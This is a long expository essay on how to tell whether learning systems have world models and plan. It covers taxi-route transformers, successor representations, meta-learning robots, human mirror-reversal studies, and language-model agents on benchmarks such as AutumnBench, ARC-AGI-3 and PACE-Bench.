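The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Vafa and colleagues define recovering a world model by a network's output, which must accept every legal sequence of turns and no others. The random-walk network still fails by that definition, which is a good reason to worry about relying on its directions. But those failures do not justify the claim that it contains nothing close to the true map. Neither paper shows that the network plans. Beckmann and colleagues found that it uses a kind of internal compass to favour legal turns in the general direction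 of the destination, which does not require comparing possible routes.

For the networks trained on shortest routes, the original diagnosis looks much better. Beckmann and colleagues applied their measures to all three networks and to a narrower one, also trained on random walks:

| Training data | Intersections read reliably | Next intersection read correctly | Success with detours |
|---|---|---|---|
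| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Varied shortest routes | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 63.1% |
| Random walks, narrower network | 99.7% | 81.9% | 77.5% |

The first two networks fail almost every trip with detours and appear to have a poor map. The third network has a good map but still fails more than a third of its trips. Someone who saw only failed trips couldn't tell whether the network that produced them had a good map or a poor one.

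The narrower network handles detours better than the large one, although its information about streets is slightly worse. Beckmann and colleagues say this is because it loses its place about a third as often. Training time may be part of the reason. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained narrower networks of the same shape for six passes through the data, because performance had generally not levelled off after one pass, which is all the original networks received. Stopping training too early may therefore have caused some of the failures that started the dispute.

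## Agents that adapt without planning

Suppose researchers train a sixth agent in many corridors, half with normal controls and half with swapped ones, and let it remember what its first move did. It always begins by pressing "right". If that takes it to the right, it keeps pressing "right", and otherwise it presses "left" from then on. When the controls are swapped, it visits cells 3, 2, 3, 4 and 5, just as the planner that corrects one shared rule does. But this agent never predicts where a move will lead. It uses the result of its first move to choose between two habits.

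This agent adapts without planning, so adaptation alone does not prove that an agent plans. The agent is a toy example, but some much more capable learners work in a similar way, and others adapt with even less knowledge of the rules.

### A table of expected visits

An agent with a successor representation can respond to a distant change in reward without simulating anything. Peter Dayan introduced the idea in 1993. For every pair of states, the agent stores

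M(s,s') = E[ 1(s₀ = s') + γ·1(s₁ = s') + γ²·1(s₂ = s') + … ]

where 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. M(s,s') is therefore the number of visits to s' that the agent expects when it starts from s and follows its current policy, with later visits counting for less. To find the value of a state, the agent multiplies these numbers by the rewards and adds them up:

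V(s) = Σ M(s,s') R(s')

*Probabilistic Successor Representations with Kalman Temporal Differences* (Geerts, Stachenfeld and Burgess, 2019) uses an example with six states. State 1 leads to 3 and then to 5, which pays $10. State 2 leads to 4 and then to 6, which pays $1. With γ = 0.9, M(1,5) and M(2,6) are both 0.9² = 0.81, so state 1 is worth $8.10 and state 2 is worth $0.81.

Now the experimenter makes one of two changes and lets the agent explore only from states 3 and 4. The first change swaps the rewards of states 5 and 6. The second keeps the rewards the same but makes state 3 lead to 6 and state 4 lead to 5. Either change makes state 2 the better place to start.

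| | M(1,5) and M(2,6) | Value of state 1 | Value of state 2 | Agent prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training | 0.81 | $8.10 | $0.81 | 1 (right) |
| Rewards swapped | 0.81 | $0.81 | $8.10 | 2 (right) |
| Links swapped | 0.81 | $8.10 | $0.81 | 1 (wrong) |

After the reward swap, the agent only has to learn the new rewards in states 5 and 6. Its table of visits is still correct, so it can immediately compute the new values. After the link swap, the agent learns new rows for states 3 and 4, but the usual learning method corrects only the row of the state it just left, so the rows for states 1 and 2 still describe the old routes. A planner with a corrected model would get both cases right, and a Q-learner would get both wrong.

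*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (2024) explains that psychologists traditionally took success after either change as a sign of model-based learning, because the learner never revisits the starting states. The successor representation weakens this inference for reward changes, including those in the original two-step task, because it lets an agent adapt to them without planning.

### How people cope with changed links

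Ida Momennejad and colleagues ran both versions of the test with people in 2017. In their first experiment, 58 participants each played 20 games. In each game, they watched sequences of pictures that ended in rewards, then saw new sequences that began with the middle pictures, and finally rated which starting picture led to more money.

The participants' preferences shifted more after reward swaps than after link swaps, but link swaps still had a clear effect compared with control games in which nothing changed. A pure planner should have handled both changes equally well, and an agent with only the standard table should have ignored the link swaps completely. The participants also took longer to answer after a link swap, which suggests that they were doing some extra work.

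The researchers also tested whether people simply find links harder to relearn than rewards. They had participants choose their own way through the rooms of a castle, then changed only the rewards, adding a large one that made a different door the best choice in one of the middle rooms. All the doors led to the same places as before, but anyone who now chose the better door would end up somewhere new. This change also makes the table of visits outdated, because it is based on the agent's old choices. Participants adapted about as often as they did to changed links, and less often than to an ordinary reward swap, so a special difficulty with links is an unlikely explanation.

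Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people combine a successor representation with some model-based calculation. The second ingredient could be replay, in which the learner goes over old experiences in memory. Suppose an agent has found out that state 3 now leads to 6, and it then recalls its old move from 1 to 3. It can correct the row for state 1 with

M(1,s') ← 1(s' = 1) + γM(3,s')

If the agent applies the whole correction, M(1,6) becomes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and M(1,5) becomes 0. It now predicts that state 1 leads to $1, although it hasn't returned to state 1. With smaller corrections or too few replays, it adapts only partly, as people did. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) describes several ways to produce model-based behaviour from the successor representation and the kind of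 step-by-step correction that Q-learning uses.

Like Sutton's Dyna, this agent simulates only between decisions, so by the definition used here it doesn't plan. That definition is arguably narrow, since the agent still links remembered moves to work out something it never experienced.

In a simulation of the human experiment by Geerts and colleagues, an agent partly adapted to the new links without any replay. The agent tracks its uncertainty about each entry in the table and which entries have tended to change together. During training, the states it expected to follow state 3 also followed state 1, so it learned that the two rows are related. When it later sees state 3 lead to state 6, it raises both M(3,6) and M(1,6).

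The method needs a lot of memory. With six states the table has 36 entries, and the agent has to store a relationship for every pair of entries, or 1,296 numbers. With 100 states it would have to store 100 million. Replay is probably a more plausible account of how people adapt, but the simulation still shows that a learner can pass a well-designed test of changed transitions, at least in part, by noticing that two forecasts usually change together.

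### Robots that recognise their own faults

Engineers often train robots in simulation, where friction, weight and motor strength never quite match those of the real machine. To make the trained robot more reliable, they vary these quantities between training episodes, a technique called dynamics randomisation. The robot may learn a single way of moving that works well enough under all the conditions it has met. If it has memory, it can instead learn to infer the current conditions from what has just happened and adjust its behaviour.

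Kuzhamuratov, Sorokin and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptation of Quadruped Robot Locomotion with Meta-Learning*, compared a fixed policy, trained with varied friction, with a policy that could infer the conditions. On a smooth table and on carpet, a small four-legged robot walked about as well with either policy, so an agent can cope with a rule change without detecting it.

A fixed policy can't cope with reversed controls in the same way, because the right command for a normal joint is wrong for a reversed one. In another set of training tasks, Kuzhamuratov and colleagues reversed the middle joint of one randomly chosen leg, or left all the legs normal. They trained the robot with PEARL, a meta-learning method that trains an agent on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one.

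PEARL works by summarising the robot's recent experience in a short list of numbers, z. Each record c of a single step contains the state, the action, the reward and the next state. A network turns each record into a rough guess about z, in the form of a bell curve with mean μ(c) and spread σ(c). PEARL then multiplies the guesses together:

q(z | c₁, …, c_N) ∝ N(z; μ(c₁), σ(c₁)) × … × N(z; μ(c_N), σ(c_N))

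The combined curve narrows as the robot takes more steps. At the start of each episode, the robot draws a value of z from this curve and keeps it until the episode ends. A second network chooses the joint movements based on the robot's current state and z. In effect, the robot guesses which fault it has, walks as if the guess were right, and uses the result to improve its next guess.

On the real robot, the guesses were nearly random at first. By about the fourth episode, the robot routinely reached its destination, although it walked less well with a reversed front leg than with a reversed hind leg. Episodes last at most 16 seconds, so the robot adapted very quickly to a real change in the transition dynamics. Its weights stayed fixed, and no part of the system simulates upcoming steps or compares possible futures. Its designers trained z to help estimate future reward, not to predict where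 the legs would go.

Kuzhamuratov and colleagues then reversed the joints of two legs at once, which had never happened in training. The real robot managed three of the six possible pairs of legs and fell at the beginning of the episode with the other three. The simulated robot failed only when both front legs were reversed.

The successes suggest that the robot had learned more than a list of five separate cases. But the failures don't reveal much about what it lacked. Two of the three pairs on which the real robot failed didn't cause the same trouble in simulation, so part of the problem must come from differences between the simulated and real bodies. A robot that falls immediately also gets little useful experience from which to infer what is wrong.

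### Networks that learn to adapt

Meta-learning can also produce the pattern of choices that psychologists look for in the two-step task. In 2018, Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind trained a recurrent network on many episodes of the task with a model-free method, then froze its weights and ran it on more episodes. The network was more likely to switch its first choice when a reward followed a rare transition, as a planner would be.

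The network could do this only by using its memory of recent rounds, since its weights no longer changed. It might have done so without planning, by keeping a running estimate of which second stage is better, as Akam and colleagues' latent-state agent does. It could also have learned to simulate the task internally, as the Sokoban network apparently learned to extend and compare routes. The first network's choices in the original task fit both explanations.

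How well such networks adapt depends heavily on what varied during training. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces*, Sinii, Nikulin and colleagues (2024) examined a transformer trained by Algorithm Distillation. The transformer learns to predict the next action of another program, here a Q-learner, from long records of that program getting better at a task. It can then improve at a new task of the same kind just by reading the record of its own attempts.

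The main test takes place in a dark room, a grid in which the agent sees only its own coordinates and has to find a hidden goal. Each action is a series of three steps, such as "up, up, left". Each step has five options (four directions and standing still), so there are 125 possible actions. The transformer trained on 50 of them. It could find new goals, but its success rate dropped when the researchers shuffled the actions so that each output did what another had done before, and adding shuffled actions to the training data did not help.

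The researchers then redesigned the network so that it could not learn a fixed meaning for each action. Their version, Headless-AD, gives each action a new random code at every training step. The code carries no information about what the action does, so the network has to rely on the record of what happened when the agent used it. Headless-AD performed well with shuffled actions, with 75 actions it had never used, and with all 125 together.

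Neither version has a component for predicting the next state. The researchers turned the first into the second by removing a fixed connection between outputs and meanings, without adding a planner. The first network's failure with shuffled actions therefore doesn't show that only a planner could have handled them.

It is less clear whether Headless-AD learned where each of its actions led. The agent receives its reward as soon as it passes through the goal, so it could also do well by trying actions and remembering which ones were rewarded. Moving the goal after the agent has had some practice would help distinguish these two explanations. If the agent has learned where its actions lead, it should be able to use actions that have never been rewarded as soon as it discovers the new goal.

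### Reversed controls and the human hand

In mirror-reversal experiments, people face something very like a reversed joystick. A participant reaches for a target without seeing their hand, and a cursor on a screen shows where the hand has gone. The experimenter then flips the cursor's position across a line, so it moves left when the hand moves right.

Researchers had long explained how people adapt to altered feedback by positing a forward model, an internal predictor of what a movement will do. On this theory, the motor system corrects the model after an error and uses it to plan the next movement. In *Did We Get Sensorimotor Adaptation Wrong?*, Hadjiosif, Krakauer and Haith (2021) tested a simpler explanation, that the motor system uses the error to adjust the movement directly. They accept that the brain uses forward models to keep track of the body, but asked whether it also uses them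 to choose movements.

Most ordinary changes can't distinguish between the two explanations. If the cursor always lands a little to the left of where it should, someone who corrects a model and plans with it will aim further right, but so will someone who just shifts each movement opposite to the last error.

With a mirror, however, direct adjustment makes the error larger. If the hand lands 2 cm to the right of the target, the cursor appears 2 cm to the left, and direct adjustment moves the hand even further right. A person who learns that the cursor now goes the opposite way and plans accordingly will move the hand left, which shrinks the error.

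In three experiments with 47 participants, Hadjiosif and colleagues found that automatic adaptation made the errors larger. The study provides strong evidence for direct adjustment, but larger errors alone would not be enough, because a planner whose model could represent a sideways shift of the cursor but not a flip would also correct the wrong way. Hadjiosif and colleagues also relied on how the errors changed over time and differed between targets, and reported that this pattern fitted direct adjustment but not learning through a forward model.

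People can learn to use mirrors, as dentists do when they drill teeth that they see only in a mirror. According to *Indirect feedback hinders explicit sensorimotor adaptation* (2025), people adapt to mirror reversal mainly through deliberate strategies, such as aiming at the other side of the target. In *Implicit adaptation to mirror reversal is in the correct coordinate system*, Wang and Taylor tried to remove these strategies. They made the cursor move in the mirrored direction of the target no matter where the hand went, told participants that they couldn't control it, and asked them to ignore it and reach straight for the target. The 13 participants' hands still drifted in the wrong direction for a mirror reversal. After three days and more than 3,600 reaches, the drift had weakened only moderately.

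Longer practice may correct the automatic process as well. In *Learning course adjustments during arm movements with reversed sensitivity derivatives* (2010), participants had to correct their reach when the target jumped mid-movement. After training with reversed feedback, they often did so without first going the wrong way. The paper's explanation is that the brain estimates how a change in a command will change the error. After an ordinary shift or magnification, that estimate still has the right sign, so people can improve without revising it, but a mirror makes the sign wrong.

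A person can therefore deliberately adapt to a mirror while an automatic process works against that adaptation. Whether the person "has a model" of the mirror depends on which process the experiment measures.

### Why the algorithms ignored the mirror

*What deep reinforcement learning tells us about human motor learning and vice-versa* (Garibbo, Ludwig and colleagues, 2022) tested three learning algorithms on a simplified mirror task. Two were model-free: REINFORCE, which repeats actions that earned more than expected, and DDPG, which learns to predict the reward for each action. The third, a model-based algorithm, learns to predict where a movement will end and uses the predicted reward to improve its policy. All three kept improving after the mirror reversal, while people get worse.

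It would be a mistake to conclude that the algorithms adapt better than people. The task is simple enough to see why. Let a be how far the hand lands to the right of the target. The cursor's distance from the target is

error = w·a

where w is positive before the reversal and negative after it. The reward is minus the square of this error, −w²a², which doesn't depend on the sign of w. Every movement earns exactly what it earned before, and the best movement is still a = 0. For the two model-free algorithms, which learn only from actions and rewards, nothing has changed.

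The model-based algorithm also succeeds without needing to notice the mirror. Write ŵ for its own estimate of w. It works out the error it expects, ŵ·a, and multiplies it by ŵ to find out which way to move. Apart from a constant that sets the size of the step, and assuming that the model has the target's position right, its correction is

−ŵ²a

This always points towards the target, even when ŵ has the wrong sign. With the hand 2 cm to the right, the algorithm moves it left because its outdated model still places the cursor on the right, but it would also move the hand left with a corrected model.

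Garibbo and colleagues then designed an algorithm called MB-DPG, which starts from the error it observes, w·a, and uses its model only to decide which way to correct. The correction becomes

−w·ŵ·a

Before the reversal, w and ŵ have the same sign and the hand moves towards the target. Afterwards they have opposite signs, so the hand moves away until the algorithm learns to flip the sign of ŵ. Like people, MB-DPG gets worse when the mirror appears. It recovers quickly when the experimenter instead rotates the feedback by 30 degrees, because ŵ still has the correct sign after a rotation of that size. People also recover from such a rotation within a few attempts.

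To match the human results closely, the researchers had to slow the model's learning, limit the effect of large errors, and add a source of feedback other than vision. They had reasons for each change, but with so many adjustments, a good fit is only moderate evidence that people learn this way.

MB-DPG's errors grow under a mirror, as direct adjustment predicts, even though it contains a learned forward model. It doesn't use that model to compare the results of possible movements, so it is consistent with Hadjiosif and colleagues' main claim that people were not choosing movements by planning with a forward model. But it complicates their conclusion, because the same behaviour could also come from a system that uses a forward model in a more limited role.

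A rule-change test can also be badly misleading if the change leaves the best action the same. When a mirror line runs through the target, for example, it reverses the effect of every sideways movement without changing which movement is best. Two algorithms with no model and one with an outdated model all kept improving under this change, and a researcher who recorded only their scores might have concluded that all three had adapted. The robot with a reversed joint faced a much better test, because it had to issue different commands to reach the same place.

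### Is recognising the rules a world model?

People who think adaptation reveals a model can accept nearly all of this and still argue that the robot has a world model, even if it doesn't simulate anything. They can argue that the robot has to find out which of its joints is reversed, and that this is knowledge of how its world works. After a few episodes, an observer could read the fault from z, because the values for different faults form separate clusters.

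This reply is right that the robot has gained information about its transition dynamics, but a label for the fault is not by itself a world model. Knowing that the left hind joint is reversed helps to predict the robot's next position only if one also knows how its body moves. The network may encode that too, but Kuzhamuratov and colleagues didn't test for it. A test could train a probe to predict the next state from the network's activity, including for commands that the robot would not normally choose.

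The successor representation is another borderline case. Carvalho and colleagues describe it as a compilation of the transition probabilities that discards information about individual transitions. If the table is complete and exact, however, one can work backwards from it:

T_π = (I − M⁻¹) / γ

Here I is the identity matrix, and T_π gives the probability of each next state when the agent follows its usual policy. The table therefore contains a model of where the agent's usual behaviour leads, but it generally lacks the results of actions that the policy never takes, which the agent needs when its usual route closes.

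Richens and Everitt's theorem supports the reply for agents that adapt nearly perfectly to a wide enough range of announced changes, since those agents must contain a causal model that can be recovered from them. The examples here cover a much narrower range. The corridor agent with two habits needs to distinguish only two conditions, and an observer predicting its movements would have to supply almost everything else about corridors from their own knowledge.

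Both sides could then agree that an agent which adapts to reversed controls has learned something about its world, but they would still disagree about how much it knows and how it uses that knowledge to choose actions. Swapping the corridor's controls in cell 3 only can help show how much it knows. The agent with two habits will press "left" for the rest of the episode and never reach the goal. A planner that keeps a separate entry for each move can represent this change, and it can reach the goal once it has corrected the entries for that cell. But failure wouldn't rule out planning, because the planner with one shared rule also fails this test.

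The second question is harder to answer from behavior alone. We know the successor representation and PEARL don't simulate futures when they choose, because people designed their decision procedures and can read them. But training produced the procedures inside Headless-AD and the network that played the two-step task, and those procedures might involve planning. To find out, researchers would have to look for predicted futures inside these networks and change those predictions, as they did with the Sokoban network's routes.

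## Language-model agents in worlds with changed rules

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. It becomes an agent when a program describes a situation to it, in words or images, and carries out the action it writes in reply. Such an agent could also be tested in the corridor with swapped controls, but the result would be harder to interpret. If the prompt states that "left" and "right" have been swapped, the agent could reach the goal without learning anything from its own moves. Even without being told, it could infer the swap from one unexpected move, because its training text may include descriptions of many games with reversed controls. It can also write out its reasoning before it moves, or write a small program that simulates the corridor and use that to search for a route.

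Language-model agents have far more information to use than most of the networks in the earlier sections, such as the taxi-route transformer, which was trained only on sequences of turns. When a language-model agent copes with a changed rule, it may be recalling something similar, following an instruction, or planning with a rule it has just worked out. Its visible reasoning can help distinguish these possibilities, although the text it writes doesn't necessarily determine what it does next.

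### Rules that nobody explains

Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues proposed a procedure called WorldTest in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025). The agent gets no instructions about the rules. It first explores an environment for as long as it likes, without a reward or goal, and may reset it at any time. The experimenter tells the agent what kind of test will follow, but not the details. The experimenter then derives a second environment from the first and scores the agent's behavior there.

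Their benchmark, AutumnBench, applies this procedure to 43 small grid worlds, which include simulated plant growth and the strategy game Nim. Each world comes with three tests, for a total of 129:

- **Masked frames:** the agent watches a partly hidden sequence and picks the missing piece of the last frame from six options.
- **Change detection:** one of the rules changes at some point while the agent is acting, and the agent has to report the first step at which this happened. It gets partial credit for a late answer and none for an early one.
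- **Planning:** the agent has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, under the original rules and without resets.

Only change detection involves a rule change, and it tests whether an agent can identify when the rule changed, not whether it knows how to respond. To notice an unexpected result, an agent needs some expectation of what should have happened, so success is fairly good evidence of a world model. But in a world without randomness, an agent could also succeed by remembering every result it has seen and reporting the first that contradicts an earlier one.

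Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five models: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3-235B. People did better than every model on all three tests and in every environment. Their scores were close to the best possible, while the models often failed. However, the comparison favours the people. About 20 people attempted each problem, and the human score is the 80th percentile of their attempts, roughly the fourth best, while each model had one attempt. The researchers chose the 80th percentile because many online participants make little effort.

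Warrier and colleagues attribute the gap partly to how the models explored. People reset every environment at least once and tended to repeat similar actions afterwards, as if checking a hypothesis. Resets and waiting each made up about 12.5% of the different actions people tried. For every model, the two together made up less than 7%, and Claude never reset 31 of the 43 environments. The researchers acknowledge that this is only a correlation, and that showing that resets help would require an experiment that manipulates them.

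Their other explanation relates more closely to stale world models. In the masked-frame test, the models sometimes recognised that what they saw contradicted the rules they had inferred earlier, but still answered according to the old rules.

These results are for 2025 models, and newer models have since done far better on a related benchmark. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize announced on 25 March 2026, consists of turn-based games on a grid, with no stated rules or goals. An agent scores high by clearing levels in few actions compared with the median person who cleared them. The entries below come from ARC Prize's results table.

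| Model | Date in the table | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | 2 September 2026 | 99.95% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November 2026 | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November 2026 | 100.00% |

Part of the jump between July and September came from the harness, the program that connects the model to the game. GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% in a harness that discarded its reasoning after each action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reported a large gain from letting the model keep its reasoning and summarise older parts of the game. The 7.8% score was therefore weak evidence about whether GPT-5.6 could build a model of a game. The JEPA-TTT planner also did much worse when the researchers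 erased its learning between episodes.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with a harness that let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to write. With a harness that preserved its hidden reasoning, the model's best score was 99.9%, and it scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning effort. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, points out that GPT-6.2's perfect score also came from a harness that preserved hidden reasoning.

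GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels when run at its highest effort with its reasoning preserved. Inefficient exploration, one of the explanations for the AutumnBench gap in 2025, was therefore not a lasting limit of language models. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI.

### Models that can be read and run

GPT-6 Astra's notes give unusually direct evidence of what it had worked out. In one game it recorded the lengths of several mechanisms, which control operated each one, and a sequence of planned changes such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". In a separate setup called PRO-LONG, where it could run code, it wrote a program to find routes through a maze with guards and moving patrols, added rules for combat, modelled the patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened.

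An agent that searches a simulator it has written and then follows the result is planning by almost any definition. Researchers don't need probes to find its world model, because they can run the program and compare its output with the game. But the planner here is the language model together with its tools, as ARC Prize points out. The notes from runs without code are weaker evidence, because they could summarize decisions the model made in some other way. The harness that produced the near-perfect scores also preserved reasoning that the testers could not see.

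Much smaller models can also play by writing code. ARC Prize (2026) gave Tufa Labs its first milestone prize for open-source solutions, for an entry that used a small open model to write and run Python. Tufa Labs later won the year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%. Faisal dates the results to 4 December.

The critic Gary Marcus accepted in September that GPT-6 Astra builds explicit world models, and in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) he called the robustness of this ability the key open question. ARC-AGI-3 can't test robustness to rule changes, because each new level of a game has a new layout but keeps the same dynamics, so any rule the agent has learned stays true. The scores show that the best models of late 2026 can work out and use unfamiliar rules, but they don't measure how well these models replace a rule they have already learned.

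### Learning a rule and playing well

A game score combines learning the rules with exploring, finding the goal and planning. To measure the first of these alone, Onoda, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?*, examined the code of 20 ARC-AGI-3 games and identified 69 recurring mechanics, such as a tile that rotates whatever lands on it. An exposure is one occurrence of a mechanic that the learner has observed. Each time a mechanic occurs, the learner predicts the next frame, and the researchers score only the cells that the mechanic changes:

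accuracy = changed cells predicted correctly / all cells the mechanic changed

Scoring the whole frame would be nearly useless, because a program that copied the previous frame would get 98.8% of the cells right. The researchers count a mechanic as learned at the first exposure after which accuracy stays at 80% or more for the rest of the recording.

The learner, WARC, is a small vision network rather than a language model. It first trained on recordings of other games. It then processed recordings of a person playing a new game, updating its weights after every step.

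| Learner | Accuracy over all exposures | Mechanics learned |
|---|---|---|
| WARC | 69.1% | 81% |
| WARC without training on other games | 35.0% | 49% |
| Lookup of similar past transitions | 32.9% | 23% |
| WARC with frozen weights | 18.4% | 14% |

WARC learned about half of the mechanics within 80 exposures. That is slow compared with a person, who can learn that a tile rotates a piece after seeing it happen once or twice, but very fast for a neural network that predicts frames. Such networks usually need between ten thousand and a hundred million interactions with an environment.

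The researchers also checked whether WARC had only memorised transitions. They let it learn from one recording, froze it, and tested it on other recordings of the same game. After 10 to 19 exposures, it predicted the effects of key presses with about 80% accuracy even for combinations of key and position it had not seen, so it had learned more than a list of transitions. WARC could also overgeneralise. Once it had learned how an object moves, it tended to predict that the object would pass through the first wall in its way. The frozen version made this mistake less often because it had not learned the movement.

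Onoda and colleagues then used WARC's predictions to guide a program that explores the games by choosing actions whose results look unfamiliar. The program scored 0.15 out of 100 on its own and 0.46 with WARC. Replacing WARC with a perfect predictor of the next frame raised the score to only 1.39.

This is a clear example of an agent with a correct model and a very low score. It plans, because it compares predicted outcomes before it acts, but it seeks novelty instead of the goal. Improving its model could raise its score by barely more than one point out of 100. The measure of exposures is more informative here than the game score, and Onoda and colleagues suggest applying it to the simulators that language models write. It could then show how soon a written rule becomes correct, whether or not the agent wins.

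### When a working design stops working

*PACE-Bench* (Zhan, He and colleagues, 2026) gives language models a task much closer to a rule change. An agent starts with a Python program that builds and controls a machine in a two-dimensional physics simulator. The program works in the original environment but fails after the researchers alter properties such as friction or the strength of materials. For instance, a vehicle that drives well on rough ground might slide on ice. The goal and the available commands stay the same, and the agent has 20 attempts to repair the program. After each attempt it receives measurements, such as the peak force on a joint and when it failed.

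There are 144 pairs of original and altered environments. Some of the altered environments also change the terrain or tighten a limit, for example by widening a gap, so they don't all change only the transition dynamics. The researchers verified that every altered task has a solution and that the old design doesn't work there.

In the results published in August 2026, the best combination on the whole benchmark was Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, and Reflexion, a method that has the model analyse each failure in words. Together they solved 35.9% of the pairs in at least one of two runs. The largest models attempted only the 24 pairs about static structures, where GPT-5.5 solved 66.7% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 45.8%. OpenAI has released several stronger models since GPT-5.5, so its score is not an estimate of what the best agents can do now.

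Adding memory of past attempts sometimes made adaptation worse. Qwen3-14B solved 32.0% of the pairs when it revised its program from the feedback alone, but between 15.6% and 25.0% with three methods that stored and retrieved past experience. Zhan and colleagues found that one of these methods kept returning early, moderately successful designs to the model, which then produced more designs like them. Agents that train on an old replay buffer have a similar problem.

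The most useful part of the design is a comparison between agents that had to infer what had changed and agents that received the exact new values. These are the results for plain revision, on about 48 pairs:

| Model | Change hidden | Change disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.6% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 9.8% |

Disclosure helped the smallest model but not the larger two. Across all the methods Zhan and colleagues compared, the best result with disclosure (14.6%) was below the best without it (17.9%). They conclude that redesigning the machine is harder than working out what changed.

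That may be right, but the evidence is limited. The drop for Qwen3-14B amounts to three or four pairs, and the comparison included no frontier models. Also, an agent may know the new friction value but be unable to predict what a particular vehicle will do at that value. It could therefore fail after disclosure because its world model is poor, even if it is good at comparing designs. Giving the agent unlimited use of an accurate simulator would help separate these explanations.

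### Misleading labels and movable keys

Another way to test whether an agent relies on what it has read is to give familiar words the wrong meanings. *AutoEnv* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used language models to generate 36 text environments, eight of which have rules that contradict ordinary expectations. In one, poison restores health and water reduces it. The seven models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, averaged 40.7% in these eight environments and 34.9% in the ordinary ones, although an agent that relies on recall should do badly when the rules contradict what it has read.

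The researchers suspected that the contradictory environments happened to be easier, so they took three ordinary environments and inverted only what the agent sees. The underlying rules and rewards stayed as they were. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash:

- In a search for a weak point in an electromagnetic field, they reversed the displayed strengths and warned the agent that some meanings might be inverted. It often suspected the reversal and headed for the right kind of place, but scored only 26.67% on average.
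- In a grid with a hidden treasure, they drew open squares with the symbol for walls and walls with the symbol for open squares. The agent moved through an apparent wall, correctly concluded that the symbols were swapped, and still never found the treasure in the 40 steps allowed. It scored 0%.
- In a picture with missing pixels, they displayed each colour value as 15 minus the true value. The agent kept writing the displayed number despite repeated messages that it was wrong, and scored 8.62%.

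In the second case, the agent stated the right correction but still failed, so its failure can't be due to missing the inversion. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to inefficient exploration, because the agent kept going in simple directions instead of searching systematically. People show a similar gap between description and performance under mirror reversal, though there is no reason to think the mechanism is the same.

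In all three cases, only the display changed, which made the instructions false, while the environment's rules stayed the same. The first and third results therefore show how well the agent handled misleading labels. They don't show how it would respond if, say, moving north began to take it south. They also come from a single small model from 2025.

Training can make reversed controls, the obvious next test, much less informative. ByteDance's *Game-TARS* (2025) describes an agent that plays video games with an ordinary keyboard and mouse after training on more than 20,000 hours of play. This much practice creates strong habits, so a model trained this way might still press the space bar to jump even when the prompt says the jump key is the up arrow.

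To break the habit, the designers replaced keys at random in the training recordings and put the new meanings in the prompt. For instance, X might move the character forward instead of W. In other training examples they left out the key descriptions, so the agent had to work out what the keys did from demonstrations. They also multiplied mouse movements by random factors, which forced the agent to judge the mouse's sensitivity from the results of its earlier movements.

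Such an agent has already practised with swapped keys, so a reversed-control test can't show that it adapts to a kind of change it has never met. If the prompt announces the swap, success mainly shows that the agent follows the prompt. If the swap is unannounced, the agent could succeed by using a routine for identifying keys that it practised in training, as with the learners in the previous section that coped with shuffled actions. The agent has probably still learned something about how actions affect the screen, because its designers also trained it to identify which action had caused a change between two frames.

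An experimenter could make the changed rules somewhat less familiar to the agent by changing something that *Game-TARS* did not vary. The keys could be swapped in only one part of the map, as in the corridor with a single reversed cell, or take effect one step late. Reversing the direction in which the mouse turns the view would also be new if the random mouse factors were all positive. Interpreting any such result requires knowing what the agent trained on, which companies rarely disclose for their largest models.

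### Separating recall, inference and planning

The tests above each hold some part of the problem fixed. Together they suggest a series of conditions that an experimenter could run on the same agent and the same rule change:

| Condition | What the comparison can reveal |
|---|---|
| Rename familiar objects with made-up words but keep the rules | How much the agent relied on recall |
| Ask for predictions in places where it has not yet acted | Whether it has inferred the new rule, even if it plays badly |
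| Tell it the new rule | Whether finding the rule was the obstacle |
| Give it an accurate simulator of the changed world | Whether prediction was the obstacle, or search and choice of goal |
| Alter one rule in its notes or code | Whether its actions depend on the model it wrote down |

The last condition corresponds to writing a new route into the Sokoban network. Suppose an agent has noted that a switch opens a door, and the experimenter changes "opens" to "closes" in the note. If the agent then avoids the switch until it sees evidence to the contrary, the note was influencing its choices. If it still uses the switch to open the door, it may have been acting on something else, such as hidden reasoning that the harness preserved.

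ARC-AGI-3 would suit this test well. The code for its public games is available, and Onoda and colleagues have already modified it to record which mechanics occur. An experimenter could let an agent clear three levels of a game, then reverse one mechanic in the fourth without announcing it. Another agent of the same kind would learn the game with the reversed mechanic from the start. If the first agent needs many more exposures than the second to predict the mechanic correctly, its old model is interfering with learning, and its notes may still contain the rule from the first three levels. If it soon predicts the mechanic correctly but continues to lose, the problem is how it uses its predictions.
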